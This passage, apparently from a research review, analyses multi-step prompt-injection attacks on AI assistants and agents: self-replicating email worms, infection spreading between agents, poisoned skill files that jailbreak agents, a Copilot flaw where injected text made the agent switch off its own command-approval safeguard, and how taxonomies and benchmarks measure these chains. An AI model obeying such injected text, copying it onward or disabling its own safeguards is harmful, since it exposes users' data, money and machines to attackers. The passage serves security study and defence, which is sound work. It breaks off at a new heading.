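The researchers tested the worm on an application they had written. In the first version, the victims were virtual machines on the researchers' laptops, loaded with their own emails, and the models were Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and the open model LLaVA. The revised version used emails from Enron, the American energy company whose mail researchers often use as test data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this test covered 2,000 messages from 20 employees. In one configuration, about one in five emails that an infected assistant wrote compromised a new assistant.

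In a test over 20 successive copies, the prompt reproduced itself and did its harmful task nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If 64% is the share of chains still intact after 20 copies, each copy succeeded about 98% of the time. Retrieval, rather than copying, was probably the main limit on spread.

*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each infected client compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one in five, compromising 20 clients would take about 100 generated emails if each went to one person. The result therefore depends heavily on how many emails people let their assistants write.

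The worm also depends on nobody reading that mail before it is sent. A draft that ends with a block of strange instructions and a list of private facts would alarm most people who read it. The worm is much more dangerous where an assistant replies automatically. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated such a case with a prompt hidden in an image, which made the application forward the message as soon as it arrived.

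Because a worm copies itself, defenders can look for text that appears in both a model's input and its output. Cohen and colleagues built a detector that makes this comparison. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases, which would mean 15 false alarms in every 1,000 harmless emails. A worm that rewrites itself at each step would be harder to catch this way.

The experiments did not attack any commercial assistant, so no vendor had a product to patch, but the researchers informed OpenAI and Google. *Compositional Threat Analysis* treats the work as proof that such a worm is feasible, and notes that nobody had observed one on public email systems.

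### Infection between agents

Some applications divide a task among several agents that pass messages to each other, and only the first may read outside text. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested whether this keeps the other agents safe. The study simulated a chain of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first read an email, PDF or web page, and the rest had roles such as summarising and editing. The malicious prompt told each agent to copy the prompt to the next. The study compared it with a simpler injection that did not copy itself, using 360 pairs of user requests and attacks for scams, malware and manipulated content.

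Self-copying mattered most when each agent could see only part of the message history. In that setup, an injection that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. Stealing data took at least three compromised agents: one to read the malicious document, one to fetch the data and one to write the code that sent it out. Only the self-copying injection could do this reliably. When all agents shared the full history, its advantage shrank or reversed. With many agents sharing the full history, the injection that did not copy itself stole data about 8% more often, probably because every agent could already see the attacker's text and copying it added a step that could fail.

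An analysis of failed self-copying attacks found that GPT-4o had ignored the attack in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often failed by mangling the prompt or doing nothing. So GPT-4o, the stronger model, wasn't simply safer, because once compromised it carried out the attacker's task more accurately. Both models are now old, and two models from one company can't establish a general rule.

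Lee and Tiwari also simulated small towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. On average, it took about 5 turns to infect every agent in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. The prompt spread quickly at first, then more slowly as infected agents more often met others that already carried it.

This result also depended on getting the agents to recall the malicious prompt. Each agent kept many memories but recalled only three at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. GPT-4o gave the prompt an average importance of 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after about three turns. The attackers had to add a sentence asking for the top rating, which raised the score to 10. To spread between these agents, the prompt therefore had to persist in memory and keep being retrieved, and the model whose ratings influenced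 retrieval was itself open to injection.

Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it lowered the success rate by only 5%. Combining the label with a special character that marked other agents' text stopped every attack. But Lee and Tiwari wrote those attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated ones may succeed. The special character had seemed to work perfectly by itself until they designed an attack to defeat it, which succeeded 76% of the time.

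More recent work has tested more realistic systems. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tried fourteen attack routes on a six-agent system modelled on commercial ones. Injection succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's design cut this to 4.2%. *AgentWorm* (2026) claims the first attack to run from infection to repeated spread within a production-scale agent ecosystem. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) claims one that crosses between different agent frameworks without human action. Both worms remain research demonstrations, but they rely on files that agents reload automatically, so they depend far less than Morris II did on a search happening to retrieve them.

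### Poisoned instruction files

Many agents load a file of instructions at the start of each session. Skills often come as such files, which people share much as programmers share code. The agent may place the file's contents in its system prompt, which lets a stranger who wrote the file put instructions in the part of the context window that the developer normally controls.

In *Poisoned Skills* (October 2026), Manjusha and Emani measured how a jailbreak in such a file affects an agent's refusals. They built a simple question-answering agent and asked it 270 questions it should refuse, covering nine subjects such as malware and physical harm. With a harmless one-sentence system prompt, seven open-weight models gave forbidden answers to an average of 0.5% of the questions. With the poisoned file, the average was 44.8%, and individual models ranged from 13.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash to 68.9% for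 a Gemma 4 model.

Disguising the questions didn't help. Replacing their spaces with invisible characters left the average at 43.4%, and spelling them phonetically cut it to 30.1%. Both tests also fit the scenario poorly, because they changed the user's questions, while the attacker controls only the file.

The experiment shows that the jailbreak works from a file, but not that it works better there than in an ordinary message, because Manjusha and Emani did not test the same jailbreak in the user's message. They acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the file's added persona from that of the jailbreak techniques they borrowed. They also used another model to judge the answers and did not check the results against human judgments.

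As part of an attack chain, the result is more limited than it appears from the numbers. The agent had no tools and answered one question at a time, and a user who never asks for anything forbidden would notice no difference. The experiment did not test a file that directs an agent with access to a mailbox, which would be more worrying. The file spreads because people download and reuse it, not by copying itself, and it persists because the agent loads it every time.

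### From text to control of a computer

Coding assistants are the most useful targets for an attacker because they can run commands and often have access to passwords and keys. Brodt and colleagues reviewed twenty-one incidents from 2025 and January 2026, seven of which targeted coding assistants.

CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot disclosed in August 2025, shows how injected text can give an attacker control of a machine. Copilot reads and edits project files inside a developer's code editor. It could also run commands, but normally had to ask the developer first. This approval step was the main safeguard against injected instructions running commands on the computer.

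The editor stored the setting that required approval in a file that Copilot could edit without asking. An attacker could therefore plant instructions in source code, a bug report or a web page for Copilot to turn off approvals and then run a command. The attacker could then run any program that the developer could, which security specialists call remote code execution. This was possible because the model could lift its own restrictions, so anyone who could influence the model could lift them too. Each permission looks reasonable by itself, since a coding assistant has to edit files and some developers want to turn off approvals.

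The changed setting also stayed in the file after the session ended, so Brodt and colleagues class this attack as retrieval-independent persistence. They list a similar chain against Cursor, another coding assistant, which could begin with a message in Slack or on GitHub. Microsoft patched the Copilot flaw in August 2025. This step is fairly simple to block, because software can refuse to let an agent change its own security settings without approval, whatever the model has read. The same reasoning applies to any file that sets an agent's permissions or contains instructions it will later follow.

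Once attackers can run programs on a machine, they no longer need the assistant. In demonstrations on Claude's computer-use feature in 2024 and on the coding agent Devin in 2025, researchers used an injection only to get the first command executed. In such attacks, an ordinary remote-control program such as Sliver then carries out the attacker's commands. It works even when the user doesn't open a chat, and it is more reliable than a language model, which may not follow every instruction.

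How much the attacker gains depends on where the agent runs. In a sealed-off environment with no passwords, the attacker may control little of value, but on a developer's own laptop, the attacker's program can read whatever the developer can. Patching the assistant or clearing its memory will not remove the program, because neither the program nor its instructions are stored there any longer.

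## How security taxonomies classify multi-step attacks

Security teams record attacks in shared classification schemes to compare incidents and decide what to fix first. Most schemes that cover AI assistants classify one property of an attack, such as the type of weakness or the attacker's goal, which makes a chain awkward to classify. EchoLeak is a good test case because its steps are well documented. An outsider's email got past a classifier, Copilot retrieved it and followed its instructions, and company data leaked out in the address of an image.

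### OWASP's lists of risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation best known for its ranked lists of security risks, published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first, sensitive information disclosure second, excessive agency third, supply chain risks fourth, and data or model poisoning fifth. Unbounded consumption and misinformation come next, followed by hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling.

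Excessive agency means an assistant has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires, as when an email summariser can also send email. Hidden context exposure was called system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new name covers any text that users are not meant to see but an attacker can read back. Improper output handling means passing the model's answer to a browser or another program without checking it properly.

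EchoLeak involved at least five of the ten risks. In the order of the attack, with each risk's rank in brackets, they were:

1. The attacker wrote the email so that Copilot's search would select it (vector and embedding weaknesses, ninth).
2. The model followed the email's instructions (prompt injection, first).
3. The model picked out private material from its context window (hidden context exposure, eighth).
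4. The application displayed an image with that material in its address (improper output handling, tenth).
5. The data reached the attacker (sensitive information disclosure, second).

The ranks in OWASP's list reflect how serious each risk is across all applications, so they don't show which risk came first in an attack or which would have been easiest to remove. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to last in 2026, yet a stricter filter on Copilot's answers would have stopped EchoLeak. The list has no entry for evading the classifier, but another OWASP guide, the AI Exchange's *Input threats*, lists evasion, prompt injection and the extraction of sensitive data as separate threats.

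Analysts can partly make up for this by using several entries together. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10*, which uses the 2025 numbering, classifies EchoLeak as a prompt injection that resulted in sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage. These entries record the cause and the result, but not how the email was retrieved or how the data got out.

Prompt injection ranks first in the OWASP LLM Top 10 mainly because of expert opinion. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found 6,639 detailed enough to classify. The incident data made up 25% of the ranking's weight, and the rest depended largely on a community vote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone.

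OWASP says few clean examples of injection reach a public database because defenders work so hard to stop it. That may well be true, but the way attack chains are classified is another possible explanation. If a reviewer files an attack like EchoLeak under sensitive information disclosure, because that was the damage, the injection that caused it isn't counted as injection. Counting incidents by type can therefore understate any weakness that mostly serves as an early step in a longer attack.

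OWASP released a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the first list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the second applies once the model can call tools, keep memories between sessions and trigger events. The second list includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, memory poisoning and failures that spread from one agent to another.

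These categories come closer to describing chains, since a cascading failure needs more than one event. But the list doesn't show the order in which risks occur during an attack. Fidelis Security, a security vendor, gives EchoLeak as the clearest example of the list's first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack". That name reasonably describes the email's effect on Copilot, though EchoLeak barely needed an agent. The model didn't call a tool to send the data, because the employee's browser sent it when requesting the image. OWASP advises people to read both lists, since many real incidents don't fit clearly into one or the other.

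### NIST and MITRE

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning called AI 100-2. The 2025 edition classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, what access they have and when in the system's life they act. An attacker on a generative model may want to make it unavailable, corrupt its output, obtain private information or use it for something its developer forbids. They may be able to query the model, or they may have access to the model itself, its training data or the material it reads while in use.

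Under NIST's scheme, EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection against a deployed system by an attacker who could add to the material the system read and wanted to obtain private information. The Gemini calendar flaw and the attack on Grok fit the same description, although the first used a plainly worded invitation, the second encrypted its instructions, and the data left by different routes. The categories help a developer decide which attackers to plan for. They also distinguish EchoLeak from an attack on the training data, which would need completely different safeguards. But the only information they give about the order of events is whether the attack happened during training or after deployment.

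MITRE's ATLAS describes sequences much better. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave inside computer networks, but covers attacks on AI systems. In ATLAS, a tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as gaining access or collecting data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The tactics are arranged roughly in the order attackers use them, although an attack can skip or repeat some. ATLAS also includes case studies, which list the steps of an attack in sequence and assign each to a tactic and a technique.

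A case study of EchoLeak could start with the attacker preparing an email that Copilot was likely to retrieve. It would then cover the wording that got past the classifier, the injection, the collection of data from the context window and the exfiltration through an image. Evasion would appear again near the end, because the attacker also had to get past the hyperlink filter and the content security policy.

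This format records the order of the steps but not how they depended on each other. For example, blocking the Microsoft service that relayed the image request would have stopped the zero-click version of EchoLeak but not the version with a clickable hyperlink. An attack graph can show both routes, which a single list of steps cannot. OWASP's list refers to the NIST and ATLAS categories, so a team can look up an incident in all three, but combining the labels still would not show how the steps depended on each other.

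### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues designed their scheme specifically for multi-step attacks on applications built around language models. They call the malicious input "promptware" and adapt the Cyber Kill Chain, a model of network intrusions that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. Their version has seven stages:

1. **Initial access:** the attacker's text enters the context window.
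2. **Privilege escalation:** a jailbreak gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the model finds out which data, tools and connected services it can reach.
4. **Persistence:** the instructions survive so that they can act again later.
5. **Command and control:** the assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack reaches other applications, users or devices.
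7. **Actions on objective:** the attacker steals data, moves money, runs code or achieves some other goal.

The first version of the paper listed only five stages. It left out reconnaissance and treated command and control as the most advanced form of persistence. Separating command and control from persistence makes sense, because a saved memory with fixed instructions gives the attacker much less flexibility than one that fetches new instructions.

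AgentFlayer, a demonstration against the coding assistant Cursor, shows how an attack fits the scheme. An outsider submits a support ticket containing instructions, and the company's software automatically copies it into Jira, a system where developers track their work. The ticket stays there until a developer asks Cursor to summarise open tickets. The instructions use a harmless word for the passwords and keys the attacker wants, so Cursor doesn't refuse. It then searches the developer's files and sends what it finds to the attacker, if the developer has allowed it to run tools without asking. Brodt and colleagues count five stages in this attack. Submitting the ticket gives the attacker access, the substitute word is the privilege escalation, the wait in Jira is persistence, the move from the ticket system to the developer's files is lateral movement, and the theft is the objective.

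Lockheed Martin's model puts reconnaissance first because intruders usually study a network before deciding how to enter it. Brodt and colleagues place it after entry. An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant normally cannot see which files and tools it has. Once the email is in the context window, its instructions can direct the assistant to look for those files and tools, and the assistant can use what it finds in the next step without reporting back to the attacker.

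The difference from conventional intrusions is partly one of terminology. Network intruders also explore after getting in, which ATT&CK calls discovery, and people who attack assistants often prepare beforehand. The CoSnitch researchers, for example, learned of the undocumented setting that their hyperlink relied on by questioning Copilot. An attacker who extracts a system prompt using their own account is also gathering information before approaching a victim. The promptware kill chain begins with initial access, so it has no stage for this preparation, whereas ATLAS has separate tactics for reconnaissance before entry and discovery after it.

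Brodt and colleagues don't give evasion its own stage either. They treat it as part of every stage, which is sensible because attackers may need to evade safeguards more than once. In EchoLeak, the attacker had to do so both before and after the injection, so a single evasion stage at either point would have missed some of the evasion. ATLAS instead makes evasion a tactic that can appear several times in one attack. This is more informative because it shows where a safeguard failed, whereas a list of kill-chain stages can leave out every safeguard that the attacker evaded.

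The kill chain also has no stage for the most important event in EchoLeak, when the model followed the email's instructions. Initial access is complete before the model follows any instruction, and privilege escalation applies only when an attack overcomes a refusal, which EchoLeak did not have to do. The email counts as persistent because it stayed in the mailbox, where later questions could retrieve it again. The kill chain puts EchoLeak's stages in the right order, but it groups selecting the data and getting it past two safeguards under one stage, actions on objective. Those are the steps that Microsoft could most easily have blocked.

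### Whether the chains are getting longer

Brodt and colleagues used the seven stages to compare 36 incidents and studies, including EchoLeak. The table shows how many stages each attack covered.

| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 (58%) |
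| 2025–26 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 (71%) |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 (61%) |

The paper's text gives the number of attacks that covered four or more stages as both "at least fifteen" and "at least twenty-one", but its tables add up to 22. No attack covered more than five stages. Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks used to cover two or three stages and now routinely cover four or more.

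Much of this increase depends on the three attacks from 2023. Between 2024 and 2025–26, the average number of stages rose only from 3.75 to 3.95, and the share of attacks with five stages rose from 25% to 29%. If two more of the 2024 attacks had reached four stages, the share with at least four would have been 75% that year, higher than in 2025–26. If the 22 attacks with at least four stages had been distributed at random among the 33 cases from 2024 onwards, the later period would still have led by at least its actual margin about 35% of the time. This calculation is not conclusive, because the cases are not a random sample, but it shows that the figures from 2024 onwards are weak evidence of an increase.

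Nearly every published attack has a way in and some harmful result, so nearly all attacks count as having at least two stages. In 2025–26, nearly every attack also has an entry under privilege escalation, which usually brings the count to at least three. An attack with three stages needs only one more, most often persistence or lateral movement, to count as long.

Some entries under privilege escalation are not jailbreaks. The entry for GeminiJack, an attack that stole company data through Google's Gemini, is "Zero-click RAG", which describes how the attacker's text reached the model, not how the attacker overcame a refusal. Removing it would reduce GeminiJack from four stages to three. The GitHub Copilot attack that turned off command approval fits the name "privilege escalation" better, since it gave the attacker more power. But the approval rule was part of the code editor, not something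 the model had learned in training, so getting around it was not a jailbreak in the paper's sense.

Persistence is also easy to achieve on this definition, since a malicious email counts if it stays in the mailbox. Without this retrieval-dependent persistence, the number of attacks with four or more stages falls from 22 to 17. Counting it is reasonable because such text can affect the assistant again each time it is retrieved. But it requires no extra work from the attacker, so it is poor evidence that attackers have become more sophisticated.

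The paper's two versions classify some attacks differently, which shows how much depends on judgement. The first version listed persistence for a demonstration on Claude's computer-use feature, but the current one does not. For ZombieAgent, the attack that planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, the current version changes persistence from retrieval-dependent to retrieval-independent, and lateral movement from the use of existing permissions to self-replication. These may well be corrections, but reclassifying a single attack can change the 2025–26 share by almost five percentage points, and the whole increase since 2024 was only 13 points.

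Brodt and colleagues caution that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and that the boundaries between stages are not always sharp. They offer the framework as an aid to structured thinking rather than a rigid taxonomy. This caveat is a fair defence of the framework, but it weakens the survey, because counting stages only works if people can agree on where one ends and the next begins.

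The choice of cases may also create an apparent trend towards more elaborate attacks. Most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reasons to publish something more elaborate than last year's attack. By 2025, another simple injection against a chatbot would have attracted little attention, even if criminals still preferred simple attacks. Publications show what researchers have managed to build, so a survey of them can't establish what attackers typically do.

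The evidence better supports the narrower claim that assistants have gained memories, tools and connections to other services since 2023, and that researchers have shown how to exploit them. Persistence first appears in the survey in early 2024, and lateral movement appears in none of the three attacks from 2023, three of 12 from 2024 and eight of 21 from 2025–26. The new features are a plausible cause, because an attack can't spread from a chatbot with no connections. Still, Brodt and colleagues go too far in calling lateral movement a standard component of these attacks, because 13 of the 21 most recent ones did not include it.

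The number of stages also does not measure how difficult an attack was. EchoLeak had to evade three safeguards, but doing so added no stages. An attack that faced no safeguards could have more stages if it saved a memory or opened a second application.

### Malware or prompt injection

Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all term that hides most of what happens in an attack. They think it properly describes only the entry, and that the whole sequence should be called malware. They define promptware as any input, including an image or a recording, intended to exploit a model and misuse the application's permissions.

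The practical argument for the label is that it directs attention to what happens after an attacker gets in. An application open to injection is less dangerous if it has no memory, few tools and no connection to other systems. Malware responders already know to ask whether an intruder has left anything behind, whether it is still receiving orders and where else it has spread. Those questions would have led a team investigating ZombAI to both the web page that planted the malicious memory and the memory itself, which kept ChatGPT checking a public page for orders.

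Of the attacks surveyed, worms most closely resemble conventional malware. AgentHopper, a demonstration worm, used code repositories to persist and to spread from one coding assistant to the next. It behaved much like conventional malware, although it needed a model to read and follow its instructions. Two of the three worms in the survey covered five stages, a higher proportion than in any other category.

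The label "malware" is misleading for many other attacks. Ordinary malware contains code that a processor runs, and security software can often recognise it by examining the file. The Gemini calendar attack consisted of plainly worded requests, so a scanner that examined only the words would have found nothing malicious. David C objected to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection because the comparison might lead security staff to expect a fix that does not exist. Calling a calendar invitation malware could similarly lead them to expect a scanner to catch it.

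The definition of promptware is also very broad. In late 2023, a user told a car dealership's chatbot to agree with anything and got it to accept an offer of one dollar for a vehicle. The first version of the paper includes this among the financial effects of promptware, although the dealership lost nothing. Another of its examples is AiXBT, an agent that traded cryptocurrency. In early 2025, an attacker got into the control panel that the agent's operators used to give it orders, and queued commands that made it transfer about $105,000. This had little in common with an attack by a stranger who can only send an email, and better defences against injected text would probably not have prevented it.

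Restricting "prompt injection" to the first stage also hides what the later stages have in common. In ZombAI, ChatGPT followed the attacker's instructions when it saved the attacker's memory, when it opened the public page, and when it carried out the orders it found there. At each step, the model could have disregarded the instructions or the application could have blocked the action. If injection ends when the text enters the context window, the scheme has no name for this repeated failure.

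"Prompt injection" and "malware" are both useful terms if they describe different things. "Prompt injection" is the better name for the mechanism, because the model's failure to separate instructions from data makes every stage possible. "Malware" suits attacks that install themselves in an assistant's memory or copy themselves to other users, where someone has to find and remove what the attacker left. Calling a single theft such as the Gemini calendar attack "malware" adds little and wrongly implies that the invitation contained malicious code.

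## How often chains succeed, and whether criminals use them

Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations published without a success rate. Any such rate depends on what counts as success. A model that starts to follow an attacker's instructions may lose track of them, click the wrong button or go back to the user's request. Counting an attack as successful as soon as the model starts can therefore give a much higher rate than counting only completed thefts and deletions.

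### Starting an attack and finishing it

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, measured both for agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. They ran working copies of GitLab, a code-hosting service, and a forum modelled on Reddit. The attacker had only an ordinary member's powers, and could post a comment or report a bug but not change a page's layout or edit what others had written.

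The researchers wrote 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project, adding the attacker as an owner, or changing the email address on the user's account. They combined each goal with two harmless user requests and two styles of injected text, which made 84 attacks per agent. The injected text described the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's request, so the attacker had to know what the user would ask for.

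A language model then read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the attack had diverted it from the user's request. A program checked the website's final state to see whether the attack had reached its goal. The last column of the table shows the number of completed attacks divided by the number of diversions.

| Model | Software running the agent | Diverted | Goal completed | Completed, as a share of diverted |
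|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | VisualWebArena, text only | 34.5% | 2.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | VisualWebArena, text and images | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's computer-use software | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's computer-use software | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | Tool-calling loop | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0% |
| o1 | Tool-calling loop | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

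Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence", and their test results mostly support them. When they followed GPT-4o step by step, its first action after reading the injected text served the attacker in nearly half the cases. It occasionally went back to the user's request, but it often got confused and clicked on things that helped neither the attacker nor the user. The agents also struggled with ordinary tasks on the same two sites. With no attack present, the best agent completed only 21% of them. GPT-4o mini and o1 ran in the same software and had similar training to give instructions in web pages the lowest priority, but only o1, the stronger model, completed any attacks.

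A rate of 3.6% is only three attacks out of 84, though, so the differences between the weaker agents mean little. Diversion rates are also a poor guide to completion rates. When the researchers gave o1 its instructions under a different role, diversions fell from 85.7% to 58.3%, but completed attacks fell only from 16.7% to 15.5%.

If every completed attack begins with a diversion, the success rate is the chance of diversion multiplied by the chance that a diverted agent finishes the attack. For o1, this is about 0.857 × 0.194, or 17%. An agent that was as easy to divert as o1 but always finished would complete about 86% of the attacks. The low completion rates of 2025 are therefore no reason to trust a more capable agent. A more capable agent won't necessarily complete more attacks, though, because developers have since trained models to resist diversion. This training lowers the first probability,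 while growing ability raises the second. A test must report both probabilities to show which change has the larger effect.

More recent research leaves little doubt that attackers can get agents to complete an attack. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes a system that automatically searches for injections against web agents and tests each one from start to finish. The system found 44 distinct attacks, three of which crossed from one web application into another. This is a count of working attacks, not a success rate, so it can't be compared with the WASP figures.

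### How AgentDojo keeps score

Text that hijacks an agent might also hijack a language model used as a judge. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by scoring everything with ordinary code. Its agents work in simulated versions of an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, while an attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. One function checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and another checks whether the attacker got what they wanted.

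From these checks, AgentDojo calculates three figures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

An agent that refused every request would resist every attack, but it would score badly on the first two figures. The second figure also drops when an attack misses its goal but spoils the user's task. The original tests used 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a task with an attack, and most models lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of utility under attack.

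In those tests, more capable models also tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the WASP results, that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even after accepting it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a control for this in AgentDojo. Researchers can give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request from the user. If the agent still can't do the task, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it resisted.

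### What persistent attackers achieved

WASP used simple injections the researchers wrote by hand. A competition in March and April 2025 tested agents against people with time, feedback and a financial motive. Gray Swan AI, an AI security testing company, ran it with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to break its rules, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour tested.

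About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper also reports a success rate of 12.7% for the same contest. That figure is higher because it counts sessions, and a participant could make several attempts in one session. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

Some successes were ordinary jailbreaks, such as getting an agent to write prohibited content. The results closest to an attack chain came from indirect injection, which made an agent reveal confidential information in 29.8% of sessions and take a forbidden action in 36.8%. Even these rates are higher than a stranger sending one email could expect, because participants saw at once whether an attack had worked and could revise it.

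The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. Most agents failed on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. This is less surprising given that the attacks had all worked before. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition, were also vulnerable, so the attacks were not just tailored to particular models. The paper found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between a model's capability and its resistance, unlike the clear pattern in the first AgentDojo tests.

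### What developers reported in 2026

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of indirect injection. In OpenAI's automated test, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, counted per query, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan ran the other test with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. These attacks tried to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. With Astra's safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

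The number of attempts explains only part of the difference between the two results. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 would succeed is about 3%. Gray Swan's attacks were evidently harder to resist. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in its internal test, so that test probably resembles the training more closely than an outsider's attack would.

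Anthropic reported lower figures for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% don't support a ranking, because the two sets of results differ by seven points on the same model. The passage Schneier quotes gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 20.0%, while OpenAI's card gives it 27.0%. The sets of attacks or the safeguards may have differed, and OpenAI notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of its older models.

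Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. In a restricted coding environment, no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts, even without additional safeguards, according to figures VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

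Opus 5 seems to have improved most where earlier models were weak. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic found no successful attack on its browser agents in 129 test scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%. OpenAI's version of the Gray Swan benchmark uses attacks from April 2026 or earlier, months before Astra's release, so it measures how well Astra resists known attacks. An attacker who studies Astra itself may do better.

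### Hostile text in public places

These tests cannot show whether anyone attacks assistants for gain. Evidence from outside the laboratory falls into three categories, from weakest to strongest: suspicious material that could be used in an attack, attempts on real agents, and confirmed losses of data or money. Headlines often fail to distinguish between them, and most of the companies that publish the evidence sell protection against these attacks.

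In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint both reported searching live web pages for hidden instructions to AI agents. Google examined an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) explains that some of the instructions Google found were pranks or harmless guidance, such as asking an assistant to change its tone. Others tried to manipulate search results, steal access keys or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that percentage doesn't show how many pages were involved.

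Forcepoint described ten examples. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, one contained full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another was designed to make a coding assistant delete files. A third was only meant to get assistants to credit a named person for the page's content and recommend his consulting services. Forcepoint argues that the payment instructions were too specific to be just a probe. Their specificity is reasonable evidence of what the author intended, but it doesn't show that any agent made the payment.

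Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that people were sharing tools. Forcepoint searched for stock phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. EchoLeak and the Gemini calendar attack used ordinary office language, so such a search would probably have missed them even on a public page. A web search also can't find attacks sent by email or calendar invitation.

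The antivirus company ESET examined 900,000 skills, which are add-ons that people download for their agents from public collections. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories*, the number ESET considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000 during the first half of 2026. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, or about 0.3% of those examined. Some of the growth may be due to an increase in the total number of skills. These are also ESET's own classifications, and a harmful skill does nothing until someone installs it.

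Ox Security, which sells software security tools, surveyed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the flagged Model Context Protocol servers, which supply tools to agents, contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions. Among flagged agent skills, the share was 26%, and none ran hostile code on installation. These percentages cover only the components Ox flagged, so they don't show how common such attacks are among all servers or skills. The findings suggest that an attacker may not need to write a malicious program to misuse an agent, and that a scanner that checks only code will miss some of these components.

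### Attempts on real agents

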